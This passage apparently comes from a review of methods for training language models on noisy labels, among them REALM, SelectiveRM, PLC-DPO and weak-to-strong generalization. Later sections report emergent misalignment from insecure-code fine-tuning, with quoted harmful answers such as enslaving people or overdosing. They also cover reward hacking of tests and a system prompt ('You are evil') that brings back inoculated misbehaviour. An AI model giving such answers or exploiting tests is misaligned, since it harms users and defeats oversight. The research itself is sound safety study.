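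On three text classification datasets with real annotators of mixed ability, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The alternatives included majority voting, which needs more than one label per text. But the researchers formed the groups from the annotators who agreed most and least with reference labels, so the gain might be smaller with an ordinary workforce. The method also needs a record of who assigned each label and a fixed list of possible labels, so it can't be used on written demonstrations.

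REALM assumes that bad annotators guess, but in simulations it still helped when each annotator made a predictable mistake of their own. But the model will probably learn a mistake that most annotators share. If nine out of ten recommend the vacuum cleaner, for example, REALM will probably rate the toxicologist who objects as unskilled.

Another approach is to leave out doubtful labels. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs whose two answers had similar scores. At one setting, this removed more than half of the data and still improved the model when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common in easy pairs as in close ones. The scores came from the same reward model that had defined the true labels, a perfect reference that no developer has.

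SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, looks for labels that don't fit those of similar examples. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Matching the label of example $i$ with the model's prediction for example $j$ costs

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are lists of numbers that represent the two texts, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat{r}_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ measures how far apart those two are. The cost is low if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. If the developer estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, the method matches only the cheapest 80% and ignores the rest for that training step.

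In the HelpSteer test, this raised the share of variation explained to 30.8%. The benefit for a finished language model was smaller. When Pan and colleagues used the reward model to train Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 74.5% for safety on HarmBench, compared with 72.7% after ordinary reward modelling. SelectiveRM assumes that similar texts deserve similar labels and that right labels are more consistent than wrong ones. Systematic errors break the second assumption because they make wrong labels agree with one another.

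The right remedy also depends on the type of error. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large language models mark names in text, such as those of people, places or chemicals, and trained small models on the result. In a collection of medical texts, the large models mostly erred by missing names. The researchers left a word out of the loss if the small model disagreed with its label and had low confidence. This cut the F1 score from 69.6 to 64.4 when applied to every kind of label, but raised it to 70.7 when applied only to words labelled "not a name".

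### Reversing suspicious preferences

A flipped preference is still informative if training can recognise it and turn it round. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do this while the model trains. Their evidence is the margin that DPO already computes,

$$m = \beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l$$

which is positive if training has so far moved the model towards the labelled winner. They subtract the recent average margin and divide by the recent spread to get a standardised value $z$. The method then splits the pair's weight between three treatments:

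| Treatment | Its weight is largest when | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | $z$ is well above zero | $-\log \sigma(m)$ |
| Reverse the label | $z$ is well below zero | $-\log \sigma(-m)$ |
| Treat the pair as a tie | $z$ is near zero | $\log(1 + e^{\lvert m \rvert})$ |

The loss for a tie is smallest when the model favours neither answer. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins are not very informative at first, and corrections have more influence as the weights become more decisive. Without these precautions, the average win rate against ordinary DPO in one set of tests fell from 59.0% to 48.9%. Without the option of reversing a label, it fell to 51.6%.

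Cho and colleagues swapped between 5% and 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the result. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels. ROPO combines a loss designed for noisy labels with filtering, and Dr. DPO adjusts for the reliability of each pair.

| Method | 5% swapped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
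| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |

The test has only 80 questions, so each figure could easily be off by 10 points, and the apparent improvement at 20% is presumably chance. PLC-DPO also won 66.9% when no labels had been swapped, so part of its advantage must come from something other than undoing the swaps, such as correcting mistakes already in the data or training less strongly on close pairs.

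The treatment weights are a poor guide to how many labels are wrong. With 5% of labels swapped, the method gave about 27% of its total weight to reversal, and with 30% swapped it gave 47%. Subtracting the average margin may be part of the reason, since it can make a pair look suspicious just because its margin is below average. Cho and colleagues say that the weights are for deciding how to train on a pair and don't establish whether its label is right.

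The method relies on the model's predictions, so it has the same weakness as the automatic flipping in *RLTHF*. If the model shares a bias with the wrong labels, the method may reverse correct ones. Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the dataset, such as new labels from better-informed people.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

The remedies that trust the model's judgement over a label assume that the model sometimes knows better than its annotator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for people. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels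 to find its ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied the weak model would recover none of it.

When GPT-4 was fine-tuned on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities from pretraining, because a model can still learn from imperfect labels which task to do.

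The students recovered only about 10% of the gap when they learned to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred. This result is discouraging for developers because the experiment is the closest to real preference training. A strong student can also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes, especially if it trains for a long time.

Later theoretical work makes the condition more precise. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a simplified setting in which models predict numbers. They showed that, under certain assumptions,

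$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. A student that fits every label perfectly therefore has no guaranteed improvement. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, though. The result assumes that the strong model's representation of the data is good enough to express the right answer.

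A student without a head start tends to inherit its teacher's mistakes. In the experiments of Merdjanovska and colleagues, the small models had far fewer parameters than the language models that labelled their data:

| Dataset | Labelling model | Small model, model's labels | Small model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
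| BC5CDR (medical) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

All the figures are F1 scores. The small models could do much better with correct labels, but with a language model's labels they finished within about 3 points of that model. Masking doubtful words raised scores by an average of 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset, which recovered only a small part of the loss. If one model labels all the data, the model trained on it should therefore be roughly as good as the annotator, unless it started with more knowledge of the task.

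### Bad examples that change unrelated behaviour

Wrong labels in one subject can also affect a model's answers in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples don't discuss ethics, people or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. When a user complained of boredom, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave clearly harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, versus 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a broader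 set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better measure of the effect.

A control experiment helps explain the result. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to the open questions, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. In the control data the assistant does what the user asked, whereas in the original data it deceives someone who trusts it, and a model can fit the original data by becoming more harmful in general.

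Unlike random label flips, these errors all push the model in the same direction, because each of the 6,000 examples presents a harmful answer as one to imitate. Ordinary checks can miss these errors because the code does what the user requested and only an expert would notice the flaw.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found the same effect with wrong advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice within a subject, broad misbehaviour appeared once between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. They also used a sparse autoencoder to find an internal feature, associated with villainous characters, that became more active in misaligned models. In some cases the feature's activity rose with only 5% bad data, before the behavioural tests showed any problem.

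Many preference datasets have estimated error rates above 25%, but training on them won't necessarily make a model malicious. Most of their errors are probably choices between two acceptable answers, while OpenAI's bad examples all gave wrong advice. Those examples are more like a batch of demonstrations from one careless supplier or one faulty model. The damage was also fairly easy to undo, since a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

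The measured effect also depends on the test. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3 14B gave unsafe answers to attack prompts. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate from 40.8% to 45.4%, and fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 47.9%. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Betley and colleagues found that their model usually still refused directly harmful requests. Some of the change after training on bad data may come from fine-tuning itself, so an experiment needs a control model trained on good data.

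Wang and colleagues also tried to predict such side effects before training, including preferences that pass between models through subliminal learning. A keyword search and GPT-4o failed to find anything wrong with datasets that later changed a model's preferences. Their method averages the internal activity that the dataset produces in the model before training, then adds this average to the model's activity as the model answers test questions. This takes about a fifth of the computation needed for fine-tuning.

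The method's predictions varied in accuracy. For one dataset, it predicted that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, and the trained model did so 30.0% of the time. For another, it predicted that the model would name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader in 22.0% of answers, but the actual figure was 98.4%. For a third, it predicted a stronger preference for New York, but the preference almost disappeared. The researchers also tested a range of strengths for the added signal and chose the one that gave the best result, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be for someone who didn't know the outcome. A warning from the method could justify a closer look at a dataset, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the dataset is harmless.

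### Naming the bad trait in the training prompt

The control with the security class suggests a safer way to train on flawed examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to each training prompt, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. For the insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model can then produce the harmful answers by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves without the instruction.

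The method can separate two traits that always occur together in the data. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. A developer could use this to keep the useful part of a dataset, such as its coding style, without relabelling every example. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a similar change worked in reinforcement learning. A model told during training that exploiting flaws in the tests was acceptable still learned to exploit them, but did not begin to misbehave more widely.

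Inoculation requires the developer to know what is wrong with the data and to describe it in an instruction. A developer who hadn't noticed a dataset's mistake about mercury wouldn't know to write one.

Prompts can also still bring out the unwanted trait. The inoculated model rarely misbehaved with no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but "You are evil" brought the harmful behaviour back fairly easily. Anyone who can write the system prompt can exploit this weakness, which the bad tag in conditional training shares. A user could also trigger the behaviour by accident. "You write insecure code" brought some of it back, and so did "You write secure code", which a company might well tell a coding assistant.
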